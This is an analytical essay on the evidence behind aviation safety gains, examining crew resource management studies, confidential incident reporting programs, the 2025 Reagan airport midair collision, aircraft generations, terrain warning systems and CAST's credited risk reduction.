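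The long decline cannot explain the 81 percent fall in the A-6 rate, but the choice of years might. The figure compares only 1986 and 1990, although the A-6 units began CRM training in 1988, which makes 1987 the natural baseline. Regression to the mean is also likely, because the Navy introduced the training after a rise in pilot error. *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation* (Alkov, 1987) reported this rise and said that the Navy had just begun a trial program to address it. However, Diehl cites tentative figures for 1991 that show a further small decline, so the low 1990 rate was probably not just luck.

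The size of the fall is itself a reason to doubt that CRM caused all of it. Alkov found poor coordination in only 36 of 103 aircrew-caused mishaps in F-14 and A-6 jets from 1980 to 1990. Eliminating all those failures would have prevented at most 35 percent of the mishaps, less than half the reported improvement. CRM also teaches judgment and attention, so it could have prevented more than 35 percent, but something else probably contributed.

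One candidate is the trouble with the A-6's wings. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Grumman A-6E Intruder 155688, Wednesday 14 January 1987* records that the Navy had temporarily grounded 72 of the jets and restricted another 109 before a wing broke off an A-6 in a practice dive. Some of the jets had been out of service for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing's Jet Wing Program Troubled*. Crews may therefore have done different kinds of flying in 1986 and 1990, though it is unclear which year's flying was more dangerous.

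A civilian example allows a better comparison. Bell Helicopter added decision-making training to its courses for pilots of its Jetranger model. Between 1983–1986 and 1987–1990, the Jetranger's worldwide rate of accidents from human error fell by 36 percent, while its rate of accidents from mechanical causes fell by 8 percent. Decision training should not prevent mechanical failures, so the larger fall in human-error accidents is some evidence that it worked. But in the United States, human-error accidents also fell by 25 percent in other single-engine helicopters. Bell attributed this to its trainees, many of whom also flew those helicopters, but human error may instead have been declining across the industry.

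Diehl calculates that six such before-and-after results, taken together, are statistically significant beyond the 0.02 level. If rates were equally likely to rise or fall, six falls out of six would have a probability of 1 in 64, or 0.016. But accident rates were already declining, which makes six falls much less surprising. The six results also count the Jetranger twice, once for the world and once for the United States.

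### Counting crew failures in accident reports

If CRM works as intended, accidents caused by poor teamwork should become rarer even when the total does not change. Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, looked for this in 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. An experienced commercial pilot read the NTSB's report on each one and classified any pilot errors. The rates below are per 10 million flights:

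| Type of mishap | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mishaps | 34.0 | 33.7 | −1% |
| Any pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 | −40% |
| Poor decision | 6.2 | 1.8 | −71% |
| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 | −68% |

These results fit what CRM aims to change. Crew interaction and decision making improved greatly, while carelessness and mishandling of the aircraft's motion, which CRM targets less directly, showed no trend. The overall US accident rate stayed flat despite these improvements because mishaps without pilot error became more common, particularly while aircraft were parked or being pushed back from the gate.

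However, the crew interaction figures are based on few cases. The rates imply about nine such mishaps in 1983–1987 and five in 1998–2002, when there were about 70 percent more flights. With two more mishaps in the later period, the rate would have fallen by about 55 percent instead of 68 percent. Baker and colleagues also credit technology, such as cockpit displays that help pilots avoid bad weather. A 76 percent decline in poor decisions about weather accounted for most of the improvement in decision making.

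The same data give a rough limit on how much CRM could have reduced the overall accident rate. Mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by 1.9 per 10 million flights, or 6 percent of the rate for all mishaps in 1983–1987. Mishaps involving any kind of pilot error fell by an amount equal to 17 percent of that overall rate. CRM could have prevented more than this only if pilot error would otherwise have increased. An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the accident totals.

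In *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, Rudari, Spence and colleagues searched NTSB records from the 1960s to 2013 for keywords associated with failures of crew resource management (CRM). The rate of matching accidents and incidents rose to a peak of 10.1 per million departures in 1997 and then fell. The researchers suggest that airlines complied with CRM policies at first and applied them in practice only later. But studies of this kind depend on what investigators choose to record, and the concept of CRM did not exist in the 1960s. The same rise would appear if crews had not changed and investigators had gradually learned to look for coordination problems and describe them in CRM terms.

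Baker and colleagues reduced this problem by having one person classify every case, though that person still relied on what the investigators had written. Growing awareness of CRM should have led investigators to report more crew failures over time, so the actual decline was, if anything, larger than Baker's team found.

By contrast, *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 1999) concluded that the initial benefits of CRM training had not lasted. At least one CRM failure occurred in about 56 percent of serious aircrew-related mishaps in 1990–1996, which was very similar to the percentage before the training. However, a share can stay constant while the rate falls. If aircrew-related mishaps dropped from 50 to 25, and those with CRM failures from 28 to 14, the share would be 56 percent both times. The training would then have reduced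 other aircrew errors as much as coordination failures, which is possible but surprising for a course that focuses on teamwork.

### The missing control group

Defenders of CRM can fairly reply that it became too widespread to test. The law now requires airlines to train pilots and cabin crew in it, so no comparable airlines without the training remain. Even in the 1980s, when only some airlines had it, each one had too few accidents for a useful comparison. This explains why nobody has measured CRM's effect on airline accidents, but it is not evidence that the effect is large.

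Supporters also cite individual flights. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost its hydraulic controls and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and Diehl reports that the NTSB recognized the value of the crew's CRM training. A Navy A-6 crew landed safely after a total hydraulic failure, and investigators also credited training in crew coordination. Such cases make the proposed mechanism believable, but they cannot show how often it works. CRM-trained crews have also had accidents, including an airline accident that the NTSB had reported on by 1983.

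Hospitals should be a better place to measure results, since patients suffer complications far more often than airliners crash. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of CRM-style training for acute care teams. The effect was 1.05 standard deviations on knowledge, 0.22 on attitudes and 1.25 on behavior, where a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores among individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 would put the average trained person ahead of about 89 percent of untrained people.

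Despite these large effects on behavior, O'Dea and colleagues found insufficient evidence of better patient outcomes or of any long-term impact. Behavior also improved greatly while attitudes barely changed, which complicates the idea that CRM works by changing attitudes. Staff may have adopted new routines without changing their views, or the behavior measures may have captured how people act when they know someone is assessing their teamwork.

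Researchers have done little since to settle the matter. Pollitt and colleagues, whose review draws on the literature and their own work as airline captains and CRM trainers, found few recent evaluations. They say many airlines have reduced the training to a compliance exercise, replacing group discussion with recycled presentations or online courses that pilots take alone. European regulators added resilience and the handling of surprise to an already crowded syllabus in 2015, while the US armed forces still teach the seven skills they chose in the 1990s. Results from the intensive seminars and simulator sessions of the 1980s may therefore be a poor guide to what a pilot gains from an online CRM course today.

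## Confidential reporting of incidents

Mistakes that don't cause an accident are common, but the people who make them have good reasons to keep quiet. A pilot who reports flying through an assigned altitude, for example, is admitting to a violation. Confidential reporting systems offer protection in exchange for the information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976, when airline accidents had already been falling for years, so the accident trend can't show what it added. A better way to judge it is to check whether anyone acted on the reports.

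### Why NASA runs the system

In 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed near Dulles airport outside Washington, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had had a near miss from the same cause. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, United alerted its own pilots, but the warning did not spread to the rest of the industry.

The FAA opened its own reporting program in May 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported incidents promptly, with exceptions for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he was director of ASRS, explains that the promise was not enough because people in aviation hesitated to describe their own errors to an agency that could punish them. The FAA asked NASA to take over because NASA does aviation research but cannot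 fine pilots or suspend their licenses.

### From a pilot's mistake to somebody else's fix

Reynard described the process in the mid-1990s, when a report went through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA a written account, with a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. A lawyer with a background in aviation reads it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the NTSB, in both cases with the names still attached.
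3. An analyst who specializes in airlines, private flying or air traffic control studies the remaining reports and may telephone the sender for details.
4. The analyst removes the strip, and NASA mails it back with a date stamp. Staff also delete the names of people and companies.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert message to an organization that could deal with it.
6. The anonymous report goes into a database that safety researchers can search.

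The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported, which matters because ASRS offers two kinds of protection. The first is that the FAA may not use the report as evidence against the sender. The second applies if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. It can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
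- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA the report within ten days.

The FAA narrowed its original waiver of penalties in 1979. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without any waiver, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, so the outcome depends on whoever receives it. ASRS reports have led to fixes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2010) describes one at Minden-Tahoe airport in Nevada, where a parachuting center's drop zone was moved after a review of the reports identified a risk of midair collisions near it. But the evidence for ASRS consists mostly of individual cases like this, which do not show how often alerts lead to changes. To measure that, an evaluator would have to sample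 alerts, count how many led to a change, and check whether the change would have happened without the alert.

### Reports to airlines and confessions by airlines

Two later programs send information directly to people who can act on it. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report to a committee that includes a representative of their company. In the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, the company reports its own violations to the FAA.

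| Program | Who reports | Who reviews the report | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (1976) | Anyone in aviation | NASA | No use of the report in enforcement; usually no penalty for an inadvertent violation |
| Voluntary disclosure (1990) | Companies | FAA | Reduced enforcement |
| ASAP (1997) | Employees of participating companies | A committee from the company, the union and the FAA | No discipline on the basis of an accepted report |

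An ASAP committee can investigate a problem and arrange a correction itself, whereas NASA can only pass the problem on. But ASAP reports are not public. An employee can also send the same account to ASRS, which makes an anonymous version public.

The FAA encourages airlines to monitor their own safety, and an airline that finds it has broken a rule can report the violation in return for more lenient treatment. These disclosures often begin with an audit.

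Both GAO and the Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA used these programs. GAO reported in 2010 that fear of penalties and the cost of equipment had kept some airlines, especially smaller ones, out of the voluntary programs, and that the FAA did not know why individual airlines stayed out. The missing airlines may differ from the participants, so hazards common among small carriers could be easy to overlook. For about half of the 13 safety databases GAO examined, managers also did not review data before it was entered. The inspector general concluded in 2009 that the FAA was missing much of ASAP's potential benefit because it had no adequate way to combine reports from different airlines and look for national trends.

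These audits assessed whether the FAA had complete, reliable data and used it well. They did not measure whether ASAP reduced accidents at the airlines that used it.

### Why more reports can mean less danger

The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report

Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents in a year and its pilots report 100 of them, or 10 percent. The next year it has 800 incidents, but pilots have come to trust the system and report 20 percent. Reports rise by 60 percent, to 160, although incidents have fallen by a fifth. If pilots had lost trust instead, reports could have fallen while flying became more dangerous.

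The FAA itself warns that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends." It adds that nobody verifies the reports, except those that lead to alerts. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

Automatic counts avoid the problem of who chooses to report, but they can still be ambiguous. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, covering moments when aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision:

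| Airport | Close calls | Interactions between aircraft | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls but not the highest rate. According to Georgetown's account, aircraft came close to colliding 31 percent more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own counts imply a rate about 11 percent lower. The researchers ask whether frequent close calls are a sign of danger or of skill in handling aircraft close together, and even a correct rate would not settle that. No aircraft collided on the taxiways of any of the four airports that month.

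### Whether airlines learn from near misses

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested whether US airlines became safer after accidents and near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. They used a Poisson regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and included fixed effects, which give each airline its own baseline. The model therefore measures whether an airline improved relative to its own record, so permanent differences in safety between airlines cannot produce the result.

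Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning. In Georgetown's account, Madsen says that airlines learned when a near miss fell into a recognized category that had caused accidents before.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the improvement after an airline's own accidents. It is a less natural explanation for learning from competitors' accidents, or for the difference between the two kinds of near miss. However, a small improvement after ambiguous near misses could have gone undetected.

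The study did not compare airlines with and without confidential reporting, so it does not measure the effect of ASRS or ASAP. It does suggest a limit on what they can achieve, because airlines did not measurably improve after near misses that involved subtle dangers. Confidential reports should be most useful for these dangers, since obvious ones often come to light anyway.

The researchers' example is a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. Each earlier success could have served as a warning, but was easier to see as evidence that the approach was safe.

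### What regulators learn, and what trust can hide

Disclosures can be useful to regulators even when they do not lead to a particular fix. In *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) found that ASAP and company disclosure both taught FAA officials things that outsiders rarely see: airlines' usual practices, how they divide up work, which problems are typical and how companies handle them. This evidence comes from case studies, which can show that officials learned something but not that accidents fell as a result.

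The programs also depend on trust between inspectors and airlines. In *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, Mills and Reiss (2017) found that trust varied between regions and often depended on how strictly the local FAA office enforced the rules. They also used another Southwest case to show that trust could lead regulators to ignore warning signs.

In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without the inspections for fuselage cracks that a safety order required. Airlines were supposed to stop a violation when they disclosed it, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. Two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, which held a hearing in 2008. The inspector general found that the FAA office had become too close to the airline and that inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's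 system for complying with such orders since 1999.

The disclosure program had therefore given the FAA the information it needed, but the local office used the airline's cooperation as a reason not to enforce the rule. A count of disclosures would have made the relationship between the office and the airline look healthy.

Mills, Koliba and Reiss (2018), in *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*, argue that ASAP is better protected against this because a union takes part alongside the airline and the FAA. The union has its own reasons to object if the company hides a problem or the regulator uses reports to punish employees. They add that disclosure works only if companies still fear fines or the loss of their operating certificates. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on few cases and interviews. Mills had earlier concluded that the FAA's voluntary programs made a worthwhile contribution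 to airline safety as a complement to ordinary regulation.

### The warnings before the 2025 collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Eagle airliner was approaching runway 33 at Washington's Reagan airport while an Army Black Hawk flew south along the Potomac on Route 4, a published helicopter route. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight and would keep clear of it. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

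The helicopter route left almost no margin for error. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet, flying above the river's east bank, would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 exceeded the height limit at some point.

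The NTSB also collected what the reporting systems and radar had recorded about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Close calls | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports from pilots | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Mandatory reports from controllers | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Voluntary reports from controllers | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
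| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Radar: within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 210 | 65 |

The annual rate of reported close calls was about 20 times as high in ASAP as in ASRS, although both took reports from airline pilots in the same airspace. ASRS alone would have shown about one close call a year. Radar data show far more close calls than the reports do, even though the radar data use a stricter definition.

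The reports described much of what went wrong in 2025. Pilots and controllers wrote about helicopters above their height limits, poor radio communication, close calls on the approach to runway 33, and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes at once. In April 2024, a pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the airliner without warning from controllers, and asked for better separation.

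These warnings did not prevent the collision, partly because nobody who could act on them had all the information. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair, the airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing program or routinely use the data the FAA published. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

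The standard safety measure also made the airport look better than average. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Pilots received these commands on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But the equipment does not issue them below 900 feet during a descent, and airliners crossed Route 4 below that height.

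The FAA had better data than this but did not use it well. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport. The FAA's reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and they did not classify any of the encounters as a near midair collision. A helicopter could pass dangerously close to an airliner without breaking a rule, because its pilot was allowed to stay clear of other aircraft by watching for them.

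Controllers at the airport had recognized the danger anyway. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Their managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

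Controllers told investigators that they were comfortable filing voluntary reports, so confidentiality was not the main obstacle. But protecting people who file reports does not guarantee that managers will welcome the contents. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until her retirement was final.

Hindsight makes some of the evidence look clearer than it was. The 85 ASAP reports were only about 0.5 percent of the 16,116 that pilots filed about the airport over the same period. Other airports may have had similar numbers of close calls without a collision, and a fair test of the warnings would include them. But anyone who compared the helicopter route with the approach path could have found the 75-foot gap without accident statistics. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB included both the placement of the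 route and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations.

### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision. Controllers had proposed this remedy years earlier, but they lacked the authority to move the route.

This case does not show that reporting rarely works, because a failed warning can end in a crash and a long public investigation, while a successful one leaves little to investigate. Nobody knows, for example, whether moving the drop zone at Minden-Tahoe prevented a collision.

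Good evidence shows that confidential reporting finds hazards, including some that standard measures miss. The evidence that it reduces accidents is much weaker. It consists of individual fixes and a plausible mechanism, but includes no measured effect on accident rates. Any estimate of how many accidents ASRS or ASAP has prevented would be a guess. The people who received the warnings and were willing to act on them also deserve part of the credit for any accidents these programs did prevent.

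## Safer aircraft, warning equipment and the rules that required them

Aircraft changed at least as much as the institutions around them. Engines became more reliable, computers took over much of the navigation, and warning systems began alerting crews to mistakes they had missed. Better machines could therefore explain much of the improvement that people credit to training or reporting. The clearest evidence that equipment made flying safer comes from devices that target one kind of accident, because other kinds can serve as a comparison group.

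### Four generations of jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets with more than 40 seats into four generations. The table gives each generation's latest ten-year average:

| Generation | Examples | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
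| 2, from 1964 | Boeing 727, DC-9, early 737s | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s | Electronic displays, navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which can prevent maneuvers that would make the aircraft stall or roll too far.

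The rates fall about 60-fold from top to bottom, but they come from different decades, and Barnett's worldwide figures imply that the risk of dying on a flight fell roughly sixfold between the decade ending in 1981 and the one ending in 2008. The gap between generations 1 and 2 is only a factor of 2.2, but this is weak evidence against the 727. Most large airlines had replaced their second-generation jets by 2008, so the figure of 1.11 probably describes old aircraft at poorer airlines.

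The rates for generations 3 and 4 cover the same ten years, so dates don't affect the comparison, but who flies the aircraft still does, because richer and better-run airlines tend to have newer jets. Accident rates depend heavily on the setting. According to the transport research magazine TR News, Western-built airliners had 0.5 accidents per million departures in the United States and Canada in 1988–1997, compared with 4.7 in Latin America and 9.5 in Africa.

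Differences between airlines can make a new aircraft look safer than it is. Suppose careful airlines have 0.1 accidents per million flights and careless ones have 1, whichever jets they fly. If careful airlines make 80 percent of the flights in new jets and 40 percent of those in old jets, the new jets will have 0.28 accidents per million flights and the old ones 0.64, so the new jets will appear more than twice as safe even though the aircraft make no difference.

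Separating accidents by type gives a better test. Over the life of each generation, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 percent lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. For runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the runway, it is 60 percent lower. Fly-by-wire protection targets loss of control, whereas only 18 percent of the fleet has equipment designed to prevent runway overruns. Much of the 60 percent may therefore reflect better airlines and airports, although Airbus also credits newer jets' energy management systems. Even if better airlines and airports explain the full 60 percent and reduced loss-of-control accidents by the same proportion, the loss-of-control rate is still more than three-quarters lower than those improvements alone would have made it (0.09 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.23).

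Luck can't plausibly explain this difference. In the ten years to 2025, generation 3 aircraft had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, while generation 4 aircraft had none in well over 100 million flights. At generation 3's rate, 100 million flights would produce six such accidents on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 400.

The overall rate for generation 4 is less certain because it is based on few accidents. Even at the 2025 level of 21 million flights a year, a rate of 0.04 per million flights would produce only about eight fatal accidents in a decade. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators have not yet established its cause. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4's flights in 2025.

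Savage thought safety technology had stalled after 1980, and wrote in the 1990s that experts still disagreed about whether fly-by-wire jets were safer than second-generation ones. The safety record since then makes it much harder to doubt that fly-by-wire jets are safer.

### Which accidents stopped happening

In a 1989 study that Rose describes, Oster and Zorn looked for the causes of an earlier improvement. They classified accidents on scheduled US domestic flights by the event that started them. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per departure at established airlines fell by 54 percent, and those that started with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Accidents that started with pilot error, controller error or another aircraft fell by at least 54 percent. Those from the remaining causes, such as weather and unfastened seat belts, must have fallen by less.

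The share of the improvement due to better equipment depends on how common equipment failures were to begin with, so the 71 percent figure is not that share. If equipment failures started a fifth of the accidents in the earlier period, their decline would account for about 14 of the 54 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the improvement.

Engines may have been part of the reason. Rose also describes a study by Kennet of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines sent engines to the maintenance shop less often, but the engines did not become more likely to shut down.

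These categories do not cleanly separate the effects of better equipment from those of better crews. A crew that copes well with a failed engine prevents an accident that Oster and Zorn would have counted under equipment failure, and a warning system that catches a pilot's mistake prevents one they would have counted under pilot error. For the same reason, either CRM or better warnings could have produced the later decline in pilot error that Baker and colleagues found.

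### A warning about the ground ahead

Ground-proximity warnings are meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realizing the danger. These accidents were the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when CAST first met in 1997, according to Potter's FAA report *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006).

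US airlines have had to carry a ground-proximity warning system since 1974. The original version mainly sensed the ground below the aircraft, so a steep mountainside could leave the crew little time to react. Its successor, TAWS, also looks ahead:

1. The system obtains the aircraft's position, often from GPS.
2. A computer compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles.
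3. If the path leads toward the ground, the system alerts the crew while they still have time to climb.

The FAA required terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) after an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the new system and require it if it worked. Two government studies then found that it could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the accidents they analyzed. The FAA issued its rule in March 2000 and gave operators of existing turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats until March 2005 to comply. ICAO set a worldwide deadline of January 2007 for larger turbine aircraft.

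Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported 15 terrain accidents in 2005, six of them involving jets, and none of the aircraft had TAWS. Airbus's figures suggest that about two-thirds of jet flights had the equipment at around that time. If terrain accidents had been equally likely with and without it, the chance that all six jets would lack it was about 1 in 1,000. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working TAWS had ever had this kind of accident.

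That perfect record ended in 2010, when an Airblue A321 hit hills near Islamabad after its crew failed to act on repeated terrain warnings.

Airlines that installed TAWS early may also have been safer in other ways, so comparing aircraft with and without it could exaggerate its effect. Comparing types of accident helps with this problem. Over the past 20 years, the share of jet flights with TAWS and navigation computers rose from 68 to 99 percent. The fatal accident rate fell by 94 percent for flight into terrain and by 72 percent for loss of control, leaving 6 percent and 28 percent of the original rates:

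relative change = 0.06 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.21

Terrain accidents therefore ended up 79 percent lower than they would have been if they had declined only as much as loss-of-control accidents.

This is a form of difference-in-differences, with another type of accident as the comparison group. It is better evidence than the overall trend because stricter regulators, richer airlines and better crew training should reduce many kinds of accident, while a terrain warning should mainly reduce terrain accidents. A rival explanation therefore has to account for why terrain accidents fell so much further than others.

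The 79 percent still reflects changes other than TAWS. Navigation computers also help crews avoid mountains, and from 2001 the Flight Safety Foundation ran a worldwide campaign against approach and landing accidents. Both would make the estimate for TAWS too high. Fly-by-wire controls were reducing loss-of-control accidents, the comparison group, which would make it too low. TAWS also had less to add in the United States, where radar coverage, low-altitude alerts for controllers and older cockpit warnings already kept terrain accidents rare.

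Collision-avoidance equipment, which tracks signals from nearby aircraft, is harder to test in this way. Congress ordered it for large airliners in 1987, a year after a collision over Cerritos, California. Midair collisions made up less than 3 percent of the risk in CAST's baseline accidents, which could mean either that the equipment had little left to prevent or that it was already working. Flight simulators are hard to test for a different reason. Crews use them to practice many emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air, so their effect would be spread across many types of accident.

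### The 83 percent credited to CAST

CAST lists terrain warnings among its completed safety measures. According to Aviation Week's *CAE to Invest C$174 in Project Falcon*, CAST won the 2008 Collier Trophy for "reducing the risk of a fatal airline accident by 83 percent." The FAA gives the same percentage for 1998–2008 but credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities."

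Neither statement explains the calculation. The 83 percent probably comes from observed accidents, because it is close to an observed fall of 82 percent in a presentation by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. CAST separately modelled what its own measures would achieve, and people can easily confuse the two kinds of figure:

| Figure | Measure | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Fatal accidents per departure, three-year average | 1997–2007 | Observed |
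| 82% | Fatal accidents per departure, five-year average | 1996–2007 | Observed |
| 83% | Fatality risk | 1998–2008 | Probably observed |
| 73% | Fatality risk removed by CAST's measures | By 2007 | Modelled |
| 74% | Fatality risk removed by CAST's measures | By 2020 | Modelled |

Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported the 65 percent fall and said the industry had missed a White House commission's goal of an 80 percent reduction in ten years. The newspaper's rounded accident rates imply a smaller fall, of about 57 percent.

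Much of the disagreement comes from how each figure counts accidents. CAST's fatality risk adds up the share of people killed in each accident, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth counts as 0.1. A count of fatal accidents counts each of them as 1. The 2007 count included the death of a mechanic who fell from a parked Boeing 737 while trying to close its door.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting date. Fatal accidents on US airlines fell from 11 in 1989 to 1 in 1993, according to NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008*. Thirteen major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997 then led to CAST's creation (AeroSafety World, 2007). Including those years in the baseline average makes the later improvement look larger, and some of that improvement is probably regression to the mean.

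The choice of starting date explains at most part of the improvement, though. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's baseline, which appears to cover 1987–2000, includes the equivalent of 43.9 aircraft lost with everyone aboard, or 3.1 a year. The team counts only 13.9 for 2000–2022, or 0.6 a year, a fall of about 80 percent even before adjusting for growth in traffic.

Worldwide risk was already halving about every decade, which explains part of the fall in American risk. An 83 percent fall would leave American risk about two-thirds below that trend. CAST would have to share the credit for the rest of the fall with new aircraft, other programs and luck.

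### How CAST modelled its own effect

CAST's analysts estimated what would have happened if its measures had been in place during past accidents. AeroSafety World describes the method. For terrain accidents, specialists reconstructed the events in ten investigation reports and scored 106 possible remedies for effectiveness. Another team judged which of them were practical and affordable. Data analysts then weighted every accident in the baseline by its severity and estimated how much the chosen measures would have reduced its risk. In simplified form:

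risk removed = sum of (severity × share of risk removed) ÷ sum of severity

For example, three invented accidents might have severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If experts judge that the measures would have removed 90 percent, 40 percent and none of the risk, respectively, the overall reduction is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 1.6, or 69 percent.

The 73 percent was a forecast, since it already appears in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *The CAST Framework and its Applicability to Cargo Operations* (2004), three years before the date it refers to. Yet AeroSafety World reported in 2007 that the risk of fatal accidents had "declined 73 percent." The figure also does not show that CAST produced 73 of the 83 points, because the model uses a different baseline and does not measure what new aircraft or other programs would have achieved without CAST.

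Equipment made up a minority of the measures but probably a larger share of their effect. The 2004 presentation groups the completed measures under ten headings. Two are plainly warning equipment, namely TAWS and a radar system that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low. Work on engine failures and precision approaches also involves equipment, while most of the rest concerns training, procedures, maintenance and culture. Flight into terrain accounted for 8.5 of the 43.9 aircraft equivalents in the baseline. If TAWS eliminated 95 percent of that risk, it would cut the total by 18 percent, about a quarter of the modelled reduction.

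The rest of the forecast depends heavily on loss of control, which made up 60 percent of the baseline risk. Even if CAST's measures had eliminated every other kind of accident, they would have had to remove more than half the loss-of-control risk to reach 73 percent. CAST's design changes for this problem applied to new aircraft designs, so few aircraft could have had them by 2007. Most of the modelled benefit must therefore have come from training and procedures, whose effect on accidents is much harder to verify.

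The model may also have been too optimistic because experts scored the measures against the same accidents they had chosen them to prevent. GAO warned in 2000 that past causes might not fully predict future accidents. It also found that only one of the five teams then implementing measures had developed a way to evaluate them. The TAWS studies used a similar retrospective method, but their prediction was later tested against new accidents. Most of CAST's other measures have had no comparable test.

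### Sharing credit between a device and a rule

TAWS shows why it is hard to divide the gains between technology and institutions. Engineers built the device, the NTSB recommended it a year before CAST existed, and the FAA made it compulsory. Airlines' voluntary safety data later showed that the device sometimes gave unnecessary warnings, which pilots were learning to ignore. CAST developed two measures to reduce these warnings, and the FAA says reports of them then fell.

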